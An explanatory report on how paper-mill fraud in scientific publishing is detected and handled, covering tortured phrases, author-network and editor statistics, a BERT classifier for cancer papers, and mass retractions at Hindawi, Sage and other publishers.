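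Even 3% of abstracts for Elsevier as a whole amounts to almost 4,200, compared with about 315 in the suspect group, and nobody knows how many of the 4,200 were machine-written. At a lower cut-off of 0.7, the detector flagged 72.1% of abstracts in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, but also 13.6% in a journal of applied mathematics and 11.2% in one on differential equations. The rates for the two mathematics journals seem more likely to reflect formulaic prose than fraud.

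Scores also varied within a single paper. In one about robot football, a passage on earlier research scored 99.98%, while part of the introduction scored 1.5% even though it contains the tortured phrase "dark coherent regulators".

A journal is easier to judge than a single paper because its total does not depend on any one abstract. If all 389 suspect abstracts had been honest translations, about 140 should have scored at least 0.9, but 315 did. The scores cannot identify which papers make up the excess, but together with the sudden drop in handling times, which the team measured without looking at the text, they give a publisher good reason to investigate.

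Reading the papers produced much stronger evidence. A paper about nursing after heart valve surgery contained a circuit diagram from a website's description of a water leak detector. Another referred readers to a Theorem 1.2 that did not exist.

A paper on logistics included spun versions of abstracts from studies it cited. One original abstract reported an accuracy of 89.97% in classifying tweets about banking and 84.02% for football. The copy kept both figures but changed banking to "the financial area" and football to soccer. In another abstract, CNN, short for convolutional neural network, had become "Cable News Network (CNN)". An editor can compare passages like these with their sources and see the copying without needing a detector's probability score.

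Cabanac and colleagues estimated that the journal had accepted about 500 questionable articles. When they checked PubPeer in June 2021, none of the 1,078 papers had comments. By 12 July Elsevier had issued expressions of concern for six special issues, formally warning that papers in them might be unreliable. Elsevier has since retracted 388 of the 409 papers that the Problematic Paper Screener lists from the journal.

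### Looking for phrases nobody has listed

The screener finds only phrases that somebody has already noticed, and most contributors work in science and engineering. In early 2025, 42 of the 6,545 fingerprints came from the humanities and social sciences. Clausse and colleagues tried to fill the gap by running social science terms and their abbreviations through Spinbot, which often changes the words but not the initials. The World Trade Organization, for example, becomes the "World Exchange Association (WTO)".

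Searches for these mismatches and the 42 existing fingerprints retrieved 650 documents. The team discarded the irrelevant and inaccessible ones, read the rest, and judged 26 problematic. A broader search for mismatched abbreviations in a German repository flagged 9,322 documents, but most of the 5,048 the team had checked were legitimate. For instance, France's National Centre for Scientific Research keeps its French initials, CNRS, when authors translate its name.

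*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the screener misses. The auditors found tortured phrases in two of the 101 papers they sampled. The screener found only nine more among the 7,375 papers from their initial search. If the same share of all those papers contained tortured phrases, there would be about 146. But two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. At 0.2%, there would be about 15, not many more than the 11 already known.

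Martel and colleagues tried to find unlisted tortured phrases automatically with SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers to fill in missing words. Their program hides each word in turn and flags it if it ranks below a threshold among SciBERT's predictions for the gap. In a sentence about computing, "intelligence" should rank high after "artificial", and "consciousness" much lower.

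They tested the program on text that other researchers had put through spinners. When it checked each word separately, its best precision was only 0.34, with a recall of 0.80. When one suspicious word was enough to flag the whole noun phrase, precision rose to 0.61 and recall to 0.87. For example, the program flagged only "profundity" in "width and profundity", a spun version of "width and depth", but that was enough to catch the phrase.

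Four in ten of the flagged phrases were still false positives. The program flagged "brain tumor", for example, and missed "convoluted neural system". Precision would be much lower in the ordinary literature, because many of the test sentences contained tortured phrases and very few papers do. *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science* puts the base rate at 3 in 10,000 articles published in 2021. Martel and colleagues propose using the program to suggest phrases for experts to check, and it seems good enough for that.

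Newer language models can make a different mistake. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to judge whether a sentence fairly represented the paper it cited. The sentence had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". The model identified the difference but classified it as a minor typo and marked the citation correct. This is only one case, but a model that can infer what the writer meant may then treat the odd wording as harmless.

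Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues later built a detector that, unlike the screener, does not depend on the Dimensions database. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* turns the fingerprints into regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for variations in the text. Publishers can run these on their own files, including unpublished manuscripts, without subscribing to Dimensions.

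The team compared the two methods in 2025 on articles that Hindawi published from 2020 to 2022. The new detector flagged 2,455 articles, and the screener had also flagged 1,948 of them, an overlap of 58%. The team then examined the top 200 results. Both methods correctly found listed phrases in 100 of them. Another 48 were false positives, which the team traced to faulty queries and to how Dimensions indexes special characters and figures. The new detector missed the remaining 52, partly because it skips tables, figures and reference lists.

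These checks established whether a listed phrase appeared in the article, not whether its authors had copied anything. The checks also covered the top 200 results, not a random sample, so the error rates may not apply to the rest.

### Spinner or language model?

In 2021, before they came across Spinbot, Cabanac and colleagues suspected that language models had produced the phrases. The publisher Sage made a similar assumption four years later, when much more was known about them.

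A paper on detecting plaques in coronary arteries, published in the *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology* in February 2022, contained "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure" and "attractive resonance" for "magnetic resonance". It also recommended a treatment for "diminishing dreariness and mortality", where "dreariness" should have been "morbidity". Cabanac reported the paper on PubPeer in March 2025, and Sage retracted it in October. The retraction notice said that tortured phrases can indicate the use of a large language model to hide copied text.

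Cabanac replied on PubPeer that this was inaccurate. He and his colleagues had reproduced tortured phrases from the paper with Spinbot, but not with language models. ChatGPT had also come out nine months after the paper. The date doesn't rule out earlier language models, but the Spinbot test is good evidence against them. Retraction Watch reports that Sage corrected the notice in January 2026, saying that it had "incorrectly cited the origin of tortured phrases".

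Language models normally use standard technical terms because the papers they learn from overwhelmingly do. An editor who believes that these models produce tortured phrases may wrongly assume that a paper without such phrases contains no AI-written text.

Language models can produce tortured text if someone asks for it. Besançon had one rewrite his abstract with a synonym for every word, and "visualization research" became "visual analytics inquiry". Cabanac's failure to reproduce tortured phrases therefore shows only that the models tend not to produce them. He has also warned that models may one day start using such phrases unasked, as more papers containing them enter the literature.

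### Have the phrases faded since ChatGPT?

Tortured phrases did not become sharply rarer in papers published in 2023, though they should have become rarer after 2022 if people who disguise copied text had switched to language models. By 13 October 2023, the screener had flagged 1,278 of that year's papers, according to Martel and colleagues, a pace of about 1,600 for the full year.

That is slightly more than the 1,500 or so papers from 2021 that Hautemulle reported, but the earlier count used only 550 phrases, compared with about 4,000 in 2023. The rate of 3 in 10,000 for articles published in 2021 is a fairer comparison because it also dates from October 2023. Nearly 6 million articles were published in 2021, so that rate gives roughly 1,800 papers. Use of spinners was therefore probably about the same in 2023 as in 2021, or slightly lower.

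Large clusters were still appearing in 2024. The Problematic Paper Screener lists 657 flagged papers from a single IEEE conference on computing and networking that year, and 418 from another on optimization and wireless communication. Two conferences don't establish a trend, but their 1,075 flagged papers are more than Hautemulle's count for all of 2019. Swart and Cabanac found that the same computer science conference series were affected year after year. Authors have little reason to give up a familiar free tool if a conference keeps accepting papers written with it.

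It is harder to tell what has happened since. The screener's total has kept rising, but it combines papers from all years, and new fingerprints keep finding old papers. Retractions are no better a guide to current practice, because they can come years after publication, as in the Sage case. By 9 October 2026, IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers flagged for tortured phrases, including one that called smart grids "savvy lattices", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

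Even a clear fall in the number of new papers with tortured phrases would be hard to interpret. It could mean that fewer people were copying, or that people who copy were using language models to disguise the text without garbling the technical terms.

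## How are paper mills found when the text reads normally?

A paper mill that writes normal prose still has to find customers, put their names on a paper and get it past an editor. Investigators look for evidence of that business, such as adverts, reused images, odd groups of co-authors, and editors who accept unusually many papers that journals later retract.

### Matching adverts to papers

The most direct evidence is an advert that gives the title of a paper before anyone has published it. In *Opening Pandora's box*, Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4,000 offers from over 200 social media channels and compared them with IEEE conference proceedings, partly by software and partly by hand. They found 1,720 advertised papers in 286 proceedings, where they made up as much as 23.5% of a single conference. The papers had more than 6,500 authors from 55 countries, and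 six-author papers were especially common.

The count has since risen. Brainard (2026), in *Hundreds of Paper-Mill Papers Peddled in Ads Were Later Published*, reports that more than 2,000 of 4,407 advertised titles had appeared in IEEE proceedings. Authorship places on some of these papers were on sale for as little as $64. IEEE is considering more screening software and closer oversight of its conference contractors.

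A match between an advertised title and a published paper is incriminating only if the advert came first, because mills often copy titles from articles already in print. When one Russian business noticed that researchers were watching its website, it added 17,763 fake contracts with titles derived from published articles, more than twice the number of real contracts. Richardson and colleagues could identify the fakes because they listed a price of zero and had no working purchase button. Otherwise, the matches would have implicated thousands of innocent authors.

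Other sellers reveal less. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) reports that the company International Publisher advertised a paper's topic, price and expected publication date, but named the journal only after payment. By March 2022 the company claimed to have sold 5,961 authorship places.

### Co-authors who never work together again

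Colleagues in a laboratory tend to write several papers together. People who buy places on the same paper probably won't meet again, so a regular customer collects many co-authors who have no connection with one another. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, measure this with the clustering coefficient. For a researcher with k co-authors, it is

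C = L / (k(k − 1)/2)

where L is the number of pairs among those co-authors who have published together, and the denominator is the number of possible pairs. Suppose someone buys places on four papers, each with three other authors, all different. That makes 12 co-authors and 66 possible pairs. Only the three pairs on each paper have published together, so C is 12/66, or about 0.18. A doctoral student who writes four papers with the same three colleagues has a coefficient of 1.

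Porter and McIntosh also expect signs in the author lists. The customers are mostly new to publishing and have no supervisor among their co-authors. The lists are long because every extra place brings in money. Papers from one Russian mill averaged 3.9 authors, compared with 2.6 in their discipline. A list of unknown authors would attract scrutiny, so mills also need a few with a track record, and they tend to use the same ones too often.

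This method picked out researchers who were connected to 37% of the papers that the Problematic Paper Screener had flagged for tortured phrases or doubtful references. That is a useful overlap for a method that ignores the text. But the method can't prove misconduct by itself, because statisticians also work with many unconnected groups, and a corrupt lead author can sell places on a genuine study without telling the colleagues who did the research.

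### The editors who accepted the papers

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (*PNAS*, August 2025), Richardson, Hong and colleagues examined the people who let such papers through. Part of the study concerns PLOS ONE, a very large journal that names the editor who handled each article. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006, handled by 18,329 editors, and had retracted 702 of them.

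Any editor can accept a bad paper, and busy editors will accept more of them. The team therefore calculated how likely each editor's number of retractions would be by chance, assuming every article had the average risk of retraction for its year. For example, if an editor accepted 100 papers in a year when the journal's retraction rate was 0.3%, five or more retractions would happen by chance only about once in 70,000 times. With so many editors to test, a few would look suspicious by chance, so the team set its threshold to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged editors to 5%.

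The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for articles that had drawn PubPeer comments. The team then added editors whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged colleagues. Counting each person once, this made 45 editors. They were 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. On those figures, PLOS ONE had retracted about 6% of the articles they accepted, compared with 0.2% of those accepted by other editors.

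More than half of the 45 editors had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group of these editors, based in four countries and active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles this group accepted, with nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

Those notices suggest that the journal investigated the papers as a set. If so, the test was wrong to assume that the retractions were independent, and one investigation could have pushed several editors over the threshold. But the editors also regularly handled one another's papers, which is suspicious even without the retractions.

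Fast acceptance was a weaker sign at *PLOS ONE* than at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. Eighty-eight editors stood out for accepting papers quickly, but few authors had papers handled by them more often than chance would explain. The journal had also at one time encouraged its editors to be quick.

PLOS responded that the problem affects the whole industry and that its journal was chosen for the analysis partly because PLOS is open, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’*. That seems fair, because the same analysis flagged 53 editors for retractions at ten Hindawi journals, and most other journals don't publish the data needed to run it.

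### Images that link unrelated papers

Reused images can connect papers that have no authors in common. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* traces this work to 2018, when Jana Christopher of FEBS Press noticed that submitted manuscripts from apparently unrelated authors contained Western blots with identical backgrounds. Western blots show proteins as dark bands, and these bands looked as if somebody had pasted them onto the background.

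Richardson and Hong's team built a network from PubPeer reports of such duplication. Each article is a point, and a line joins two articles that share an image. The network had 2,213 articles, 4,188 lines and 20 separate parts, the largest with 622 articles. Software then divided these parts into modules, which are groups of articles with many lines between them.

If a mill produces papers in batches from one stock of pictures, the papers in a module should come out at about the same time and in the same places. The team tested this with Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of items is:

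H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of a module's articles published in a given year. If all the articles come from one year, H is 0. If they are spread evenly over four years, H is 2. In nearly all modules, the articles were much more concentrated by year and by publisher than chance would allow.

This concentration fits a mill that has an arrangement with particular journals. The volunteers could also account for some of it, since someone who finds one duplicated image may well search the same journal for more.

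### Moving from journal to journal

A mill can lose an outlet when a database delists the journal. The researchers used archived copies of one business's website to track the journals where it guarantees publication. The list kept by this business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and 188 different titles appeared on it over that period.

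Scopus later delisted 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 147 (0.5%) of all 27,197 Scopus journals active that year. ARDA dropped a group of delisted journals in May 2021 and added new ones. In five of its journals, between 34% and 99% of the articles were off topic. A journal about HIV/AIDS care published a paper on roasting hazelnuts.

*The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) describes how a journal's output surges while the journal is popular with paper mills. Retractions and PubPeer comments follow, and output collapses when the mills move on.

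### How fast are mill papers increasing?

For the wider trend, the *PNAS* study used a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers compiled from experts' lists. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, which gives the last column here:

| Type of paper | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific papers | 15.0 years | 1.3 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
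| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16 times |

The last row covers only papers that somebody has identified, so part of the rise may come from people searching harder. The researchers acknowledge this, and that most mill papers have probably gone unnoticed. Their comparison is good evidence that known cases are increasing much faster than science as a whole, but the 1.5-year figure does not measure how fast fraud is growing.

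### A conference where the reviewers were suspect

A conference organiser who works with a mill can admit a whole batch of papers at once. Richardson and colleagues repeated the editor test on 19,969 IEEE conferences, treating each conference as one editor, and flagged 183 for tortured phrases and 84 for retractions. At least seven conference series had an abnormal number of papers with tortured phrases every year they ran.

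In the 2025 study *Tortured Phrases as a Sign of Possible Misconduct in Proceedings*, Swart, Fraisier-Vannier and Cabanac closely examined an IEEE conference on optimization, computing and wireless communication. It was held in Ethiopia in January 2024, yet every author gave an affiliation in India or China. The team found nonsensical text in 260 of the 324 papers they counted, with an average of 11 tortured phrases each. The screener has since flagged more than 324 papers from the conference, so the team's count was presumably incomplete.

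The team then looked up the people named in the proceedings. Six of the 34 organisers had written a total of 31 papers that drew PubPeer comments, and publishers had retracted 21 of them. Of the 134 reviewers, 31 had papers with comments about research integrity. One bad paper is weak evidence against a reviewer, and Swart and colleagues didn't compare these reviewers with those from an ordinary conference. But this part of the check would have worked just as well if the 260 papers had been in perfect English.

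Some paper mills invent peer reviewers. Kersjes's *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process* describes a mill that targeted journals where authors suggest their own reviewers. HighWire Press's *Integrity at Scale* reports that one study identified 26 invented people, half of whom had published papers and later acted as reviewers.

### A classifier for cancer papers

Mills that produce papers in bulk tend to reuse templates, changing the gene or the type of cancer and keeping the sentences much the same. The prose can read normally. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a model to recognise the templates.

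They started with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database tags as paper mill products. They added an equal number of papers presumed genuine as controls. About a third of the controls came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no mill retractions on record, and another third from four prestigious journals. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 came from China.

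The model was BERT, a small language model that researchers often retrain to sort texts into categories. It used only titles and abstracts, and estimated separately for each sentence the probability that a mill had produced it. The paper's score was the average of these probabilities. The team chose the cut-off score on the basis that they would rather miss mill papers than accuse genuine ones.

They tested the model on papers it had not seen:

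| Test set | Mill papers flagged (recall) | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the Retraction Watch set and its controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4.4%) |
| Suspected mill papers listed by image experts, with new controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) |

It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found problems with gene sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those problems.

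The team then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. The flagged share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. QUT (2026), the university where one of the researchers works, reports a peak of over 16% in 2022. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022.

### What a resemblance proves

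The model flags papers that resemble retracted ones. A flagged paper may come from a mill, but it may also be an honest study that a mill copied, or one whose authors picked up their phrasing from mill papers.

The test results allow a rough estimate of how many flags are wrong. If p is the true share of mill papers and f is the false positive rate, then

flagged share = 0.87p + f(1 − p)

If the false-positive rate f is 4.4%, as in the first test, a flagged share of 9.87% means that about 7% of cancer papers come from mills and about four in ten flags are wrong. If f is 0.9%, as in the second test, about 10% of the papers come from mills and only 8% of flags are wrong. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% of flags would be wrong if mills produced 10% of the papers.

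All of these figures assume that the model recognises ordinary honest papers as easily as it does the controls. That is doubtful, because a routine study from a provincial hospital probably looks more like mill output than an article in *Cell* does. But the model flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported a mill, so it cannot be flagging routine work indiscriminately. This is weaker evidence about recent papers, because topics and phrasing have changed since then.

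The model flagged 36% of Chinese cancer papers and 2% of American ones, and the researchers worried that it might have learned to recognise Chinese scientific English. They were partly reassured because 90% of the mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. That comparison is weak evidence because half of the test papers were controls, nearly all of them chosen from outside China. Around nine in ten of the mill papers must therefore have been Chinese, so about nine in ten of those an unbiased model missed would be Chinese too. A better check would be to run the model on a large set of Chinese papers known to be honest, but nobody has assembled one.

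Errors in the training labels are harder to see. The "paper mill" tag records how Retraction Watch's staff read a publisher's notice, and publishers require different amounts of evidence before retracting. Hindawi, which retracted papers in bulk over manipulated peer review, supplied more of the training papers than any other publisher. If a bulk retraction included some honest studies, the model learned to flag studies like them, and a test set with the same mistake would count those flags as correct. The second test set reduces the problem because its labels come from image experts, though people outside mills also manipulate images.

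The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, though the rise is too steep to dismiss. Three journals are now testing the model on submissions. Editors make the final decision, and they don't tell authors when the model flags a paper, in case mills use that information to change their templates.

### What publishers check before review

Some of the best evidence is visible only to publishers. Mills often send one manuscript to several journals at once, which a single publisher cannot detect from its own submissions alone. The STM Integrity Hub, launched in 2022 by a trade association of scientific publishers, compares submissions across its members and lets them run a shared set of tools.

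The STM Integrity Hub has grown quickly. In May 2024 it handled more than 20,000 submissions a month, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). By September 2025, STM (2025) reported that the hub had 15 independent tools and received 125,000 submissions a month from more than 35 publishers, of which about 1,000 were intercepted as suspected mill papers. An STM-commissioned report repeated the figure of 1,000 in January 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026).

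AIP Publishing, a member, notes that the 1,000 is based on participating publishers' own estimates. It amounts to 0.8% of submissions, less than half the usual estimate of 2% for fakes. Either these publishers receive fewer fakes or more than half go undetected, and the figures don't show which.

Publishers also have their own systems. Springer Nature's *Research Integrity* lists automated checks for duplicate submissions, irrelevant or retracted references and non-standard phrases, with a person verifying the decisions. Wiley's detection service flagged 10–13% of manuscripts in a pilot, according to The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024). The gap between this figure and STM's is weak evidence of which system is better, because Wiley's counts warnings and STM's counts interceptions.

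Screening can stop most submissions from a known mill. HighWire Press reports that Springer received 8,432 submissions linked to a mill called Tanu.pro and published nearly 80 of them, or under 1%. The figure leaves out any submissions that Springer failed to link to the mill.

Gore, who works for the medical publisher JMIR Publications, points out that no single warning sign is enough, but several together justify a closer look. Suppose 2% of submissions are fake and a certain sign is ten times as common in fakes as in genuine papers. A paper with that sign has a 17% chance of being fake. A second sign of the same strength raises the chance to 67%, and a third to 95%. This calculation holds only if the signs are independent, so three tools that all react to the same template provide little more evidence than one.

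### Would better prose defeat these methods?

Porter and McIntosh argue that author networks should remain useful evidence even as text generation improves. To make its author lists look natural, a mill would have to pay established academics very large sums or arrange elaborate deceptions. The argument is convincing for the parts of the business that involve people. A language model can write a different abstract for each customer at almost no cost, but the mill still has to advertise, and the model can't make an honest editor accept the paper.

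The share of cancer papers flagged by BERT stopped rising after 2022. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible explanations: better policing, delays in adding recent papers to the database, and mills using AI to move to new templates. Duplicate checks also become less useful if a mill can reword a manuscript for every journal.

Mills can also adapt the human side of their business, as ARDA did with its journals and the Russian seller did with its fake contracts. They could sell all the author slots on a paper to people at one university, so that the author list looks ordinary. Some already recruit locally, according to the *PNAS* study. These changes burden a mill more than rewording a text does, because they limit whom it can sell to or require new accomplices.

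The methods are also slow. A test based on retractions can identify a corrupt editor only after the journal has published and retracted enough of the papers that editor handled. Outsiders can run the test only where publishers release the data, and Wiley no longer offers the public archive of Hindawi articles that Richardson and Hong's team used.

The larger gap is fraud by people who don't need a mill. Singer (2025) warns in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. A researcher who fabricates a study with a language model and submits it without a mill has bought no authorship and bribed no editor. There is no advert to find, and the list of co-authors may be normal, so every method that looks for organised fraud would miss the paper.

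## What happened to the papers once they were caught?

Publishers left most of the known SCIgen papers online. When Cabanac and Labbé published their phrase search in 2021, publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed 34. They were still offering the other 197 without any warning, and charging for some of them, according to *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*.

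These papers should have been easy to deal with, since editors did not need to request data or wait for a university inquiry. Publishers may not have known about all 197, because nobody had searched for them systematically before. But even when publishers acted, they deleted almost three times as many papers as they retracted.

Hindawi had the much larger job of deciding what to do about thousands of papers, many of which at least looked like research.

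### The warnings at Hindawi

Hindawi charged authors to publish and let anyone read the articles for free. *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Wiley bought it in January 2021 for $298 million. *Is Hindawi "well-positioned for revitalization?"* (Zhang, 2023), a critical history written under a pseudonym, shows that submissions to 24 journals that later retracted papers began to climb soon after the purchase.

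Volunteers were already posting warnings on PubPeer about incoherent text and irrelevant citations. The blogger jamesclaims reports in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that Hindawi papers had drawn more than 2,000 comments there before August 2022. The same post quotes a Wiley statement that neither Wiley nor Hindawi actively monitored PubPeer, though both would investigate concerns sent to them directly.

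Some of the evidence was on the first page of the papers. The researcher Nick Wise found that 51 of the 62 corresponding authors in one special issue had given email addresses at Ma'anshan University, although none of the 51 listed it as their employer. Many of the addresses were almost consecutive, as if somebody had bought them in a block. Wise published this in October 2022, shortly after Hindawi announced its first mass retraction, but anyone handling the papers could have noticed it earlier.

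Hindawi's own investigation began in April 2022, when a chief editor raised concerns about one special issue, the company told Retraction Watch. Staff noticed irregular reviewing in the same journal, then used new software to search all of Hindawi's journals for the people involved. They found reviews containing duplicated text, reviews that came back extremely quickly, and a few people who had reviewed very many papers. They then listed the compromised reviewers and editors, mapped the connections between them and traced the papers they had handled.

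On 28 September 2022, Wiley announced that Hindawi would retract 511 papers from 16 journals. Hindawi had selected the papers based on reviewer activity alone, so it did not need to establish who or what had written them. The PubPeer volunteers could not have made the same case because they had no access to the reviews.

Hindawi ran more than 70 automated checks on manuscripts, but these did not stop corrupt guest editors. Flynn (2023), a Wiley executive, explained in *Addressing paper mills and a way forward for journal security* that impostors with fake credentials had become guest editors and used the role's independence to hijack special issues. In one case, a university inquiry concluded that a professor had stolen a former student's identity to act as guest editor. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford professor who had analysed the special issues, objected that publishers had assumed bad papers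 were slipping past honest editors, when too little scrutiny had let in dishonest editors.

### Retracting papers by the thousand

Publishers normally investigate suspect papers one at a time, which is hardly practical when there are thousands. COPE's *Addressing concerns about systematic manipulation of the publication process* (April 2023) set out an alternative for batches of papers, meaning sets whose shared features, such as similar wording, illustrations or references, suggest that they came from the same paper mill. COPE advised editors to consider all the evidence about the batch, including circumstantial evidence, and to judge whether to request the underlying data.

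The main question therefore changes from whether a particular study is false to whether a group of papers was published through manipulation. The second question is much quicker to answer, but a paper that went through a corrupt process may still report honest research.

Wiley assigned 200 editorial staff to read every paper that it thought might be compromised. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of Batch Retraction of Papers from Hindawi Journals* that a scoring system based on known warning signs helped the staff judge the papers. Hindawi gave each corresponding author a chance to agree or disagree with the retraction, then published the retraction notices in bursts. In 18 weeks, it issued more than 400 on a single day.

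From May 2023 nearly all the notices used the same text, which Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers* (2023) reproduces. It states that the investigation had found "one or more" of six indicators:

- a subject outside the scope of the journal or special issue
- discrepancies in the description of the research
- discrepancies between the research and the available data
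- inappropriate citations
- incoherent, meaningless or irrelevant content
- manipulated peer review.

The notice does not specify which indicators applied to the paper. It also says Hindawi had not investigated whether the authors knew about the manipulation.

Before the scandal, from 2009 to 2019, Hindawi had retracted an average of 26 papers a year. In 2023 it retracted more than 8,000, which exceeded any previous year's total for all publishers combined, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). The count continued to rise:

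| Period | Hindawi retractions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to January 2023 | 508 | Gao and colleagues |
| January to August 2023 | 3,936 | Science Integrity Digest |
| January to December 2023 | more than 8,000 | Retraction Watch |
| November 2022 to 20 March 2024 | 11,371 | Gao and colleagues |
| Total reported in April 2025 | more than 13,000 | Retraction Watch |

The 11,371 papers had appeared in 51 journals, and all but 31 were in identifiable special issues. One guest editor's name was on 417 of them.

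Hindawi took an average of 46 days to accept these papers after submission and 526 days to retract them after publication. Gao and colleagues argue that working in batches made the retractions faster, citing an earlier study that found an average delay of 797 days for papers in the natural sciences. But the comparison favors Hindawi, because the study ended in March 2024 and its average leaves out papers that Hindawi retracted later, after a longer delay. Three-quarters of the retracted papers in the study dated from 2022, and none of those could have been retracted more than about 810 days after publication.

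Public embarrassment could lead to a much quicker retraction. In 2022, readers on Twitter noticed that a graph in one Hindawi paper had capital Ts pasted onto it in place of error bars, which should show the uncertainty of each measurement. The journal retracted that paper the same year, but took months longer to retract dozens of others from the same special issue.

Hindawi also kept publishing suspect papers during the clean-up. *BioMed Research International* retracted nine articles from a special issue on dentistry, then added new articles on unrelated subjects to the same issue. The most recent of the 11,371 retracted papers was published in October 2023, more than a year after Wiley's first announcement.

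### What the clean-up cost, and what it missed

Hindawi stopped publishing special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023, which cost it $9 million in revenue. In March 2023, Web of Science delisted 19 of its journals. Hindawi closed four heavily compromised journals in May. In December, Wiley estimated the revenue lost in that financial year at $35–40 million and announced that it would drop the Hindawi name.

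These losses give publishers a reason to prevent another scandal, but could also make them reluctant to look for one. Hindawi did regain some standing after it acted. Web of Science delisted no more of Hindawi's journals, according to Gao and colleagues, and readmitted *BioMed Research International* after nine months.

The clean-up was still incomplete two years after it began. In 2024 jamesclaims searched the Hindawi archive for "bosom", which spinners substitute for "breast", and found an unretracted paper on breast cancer that referred to a "bosom tumor". Wiley later moved the paper to its own website unchanged.

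Even a specific complaint could go unanswered. In mid-2023 a volunteer reported a bone cancer paper that appeared to reuse figures from an article already retracted. Nineteen months later the journal had not added any notice to the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*.

### Mass retractions at other journals

Sage inherited a similar problem when it bought the publisher IOS Press in November 2023. Web of Science soon put one of the acquired journals, the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*, on hold over the quality of its articles. Sage began an investigation in early 2024 and retracted 467 papers that August, 416 the following January and 678 in April 2025. The total of 1,561 was a record for a single journal, according to Retraction Watch's *A new journal record*.

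In its notice for the final batch, Sage cites tortured phrases, irrelevant citations and signs of collusion between authors and reviewers, among other indicators. It credits anonymous PubPeer volunteers and the Problematic Paper Screener. Public evidence about the text therefore contributed more to these retractions than it had to Hindawi's first 511.

Hindawi and the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems* had both recently changed hands, but journals without a new owner can be vulnerable too. Wiley's *International Wound Journal*, which was never a Hindawi title, had retracted 27 papers by December 2024 and retracted another 242 in early 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley journal retracts over 200 more papers* (2025). The papers dated from 2022 to 2024, when submissions were growing rapidly. According to the notices, the journal had accepted each paper solely because of compromised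 peer review.

### Authors who dispute the retractions

Some authors reject the accusations entirely. Cengiz Kahraman of Istanbul Technical University, an author of 20 papers in the final batch from the *Journal of Intelligent and Fuzzy Systems*, told Retraction Watch that Sage had acted "without any reason and evidence". This is hard for an outsider to judge, because Sage lists five possible indicators in the notice and states only that it detected at least one of them.

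One of the five is citing papers that journals have since retracted for signs of manipulation. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article complained that Sage had retracted a paper for citing a study that was itself retracted 11 months later. No author could have foreseen that, and one such citation is very weak evidence of misconduct. Dozens of citations to papers from one mill would be much stronger evidence, especially if they were irrelevant to the subject. If a notice does not distinguish between these situations, readers cannot tell whether an author was careless or corrupt.

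At the *International Wound Journal*, 15% of the retraction notices recorded that the authors disagreed, while nearly 80% recorded no response. The silence is hard to interpret because some authors may have had no defence and others may never have received the message. For the Hindawi special issue with the block of university addresses, a letter to the corresponding author could well have gone to whoever bought the addresses.

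Mass retraction can also catch people who did nothing wrong. Hindawi advertised its special issues publicly, so a researcher could submit an honest paper without knowing that the guest editor worked with a mill. Even if 99% of the 11,371 retractions were justified, more than 100 would not be. The true error rate is unknown. Science Integrity Digest examined some of the retracted papers and considered their retractions sound, but did not choose the papers at random. One of these papers described treating acne on the lower legs of patients aged 40 to 79 and cited a study of foam rolling to support a claim about healing.

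Sage described a more careful procedure in Retraction Watch's *A look behind the scenes of bulk retractions from Sage* (2023). Its staff first look for innocent explanations of unusual activity, then give the authors a chance to respond, and decide each case with the journal's editor. If they cannot reach or verify an author, they go ahead without that author's response.

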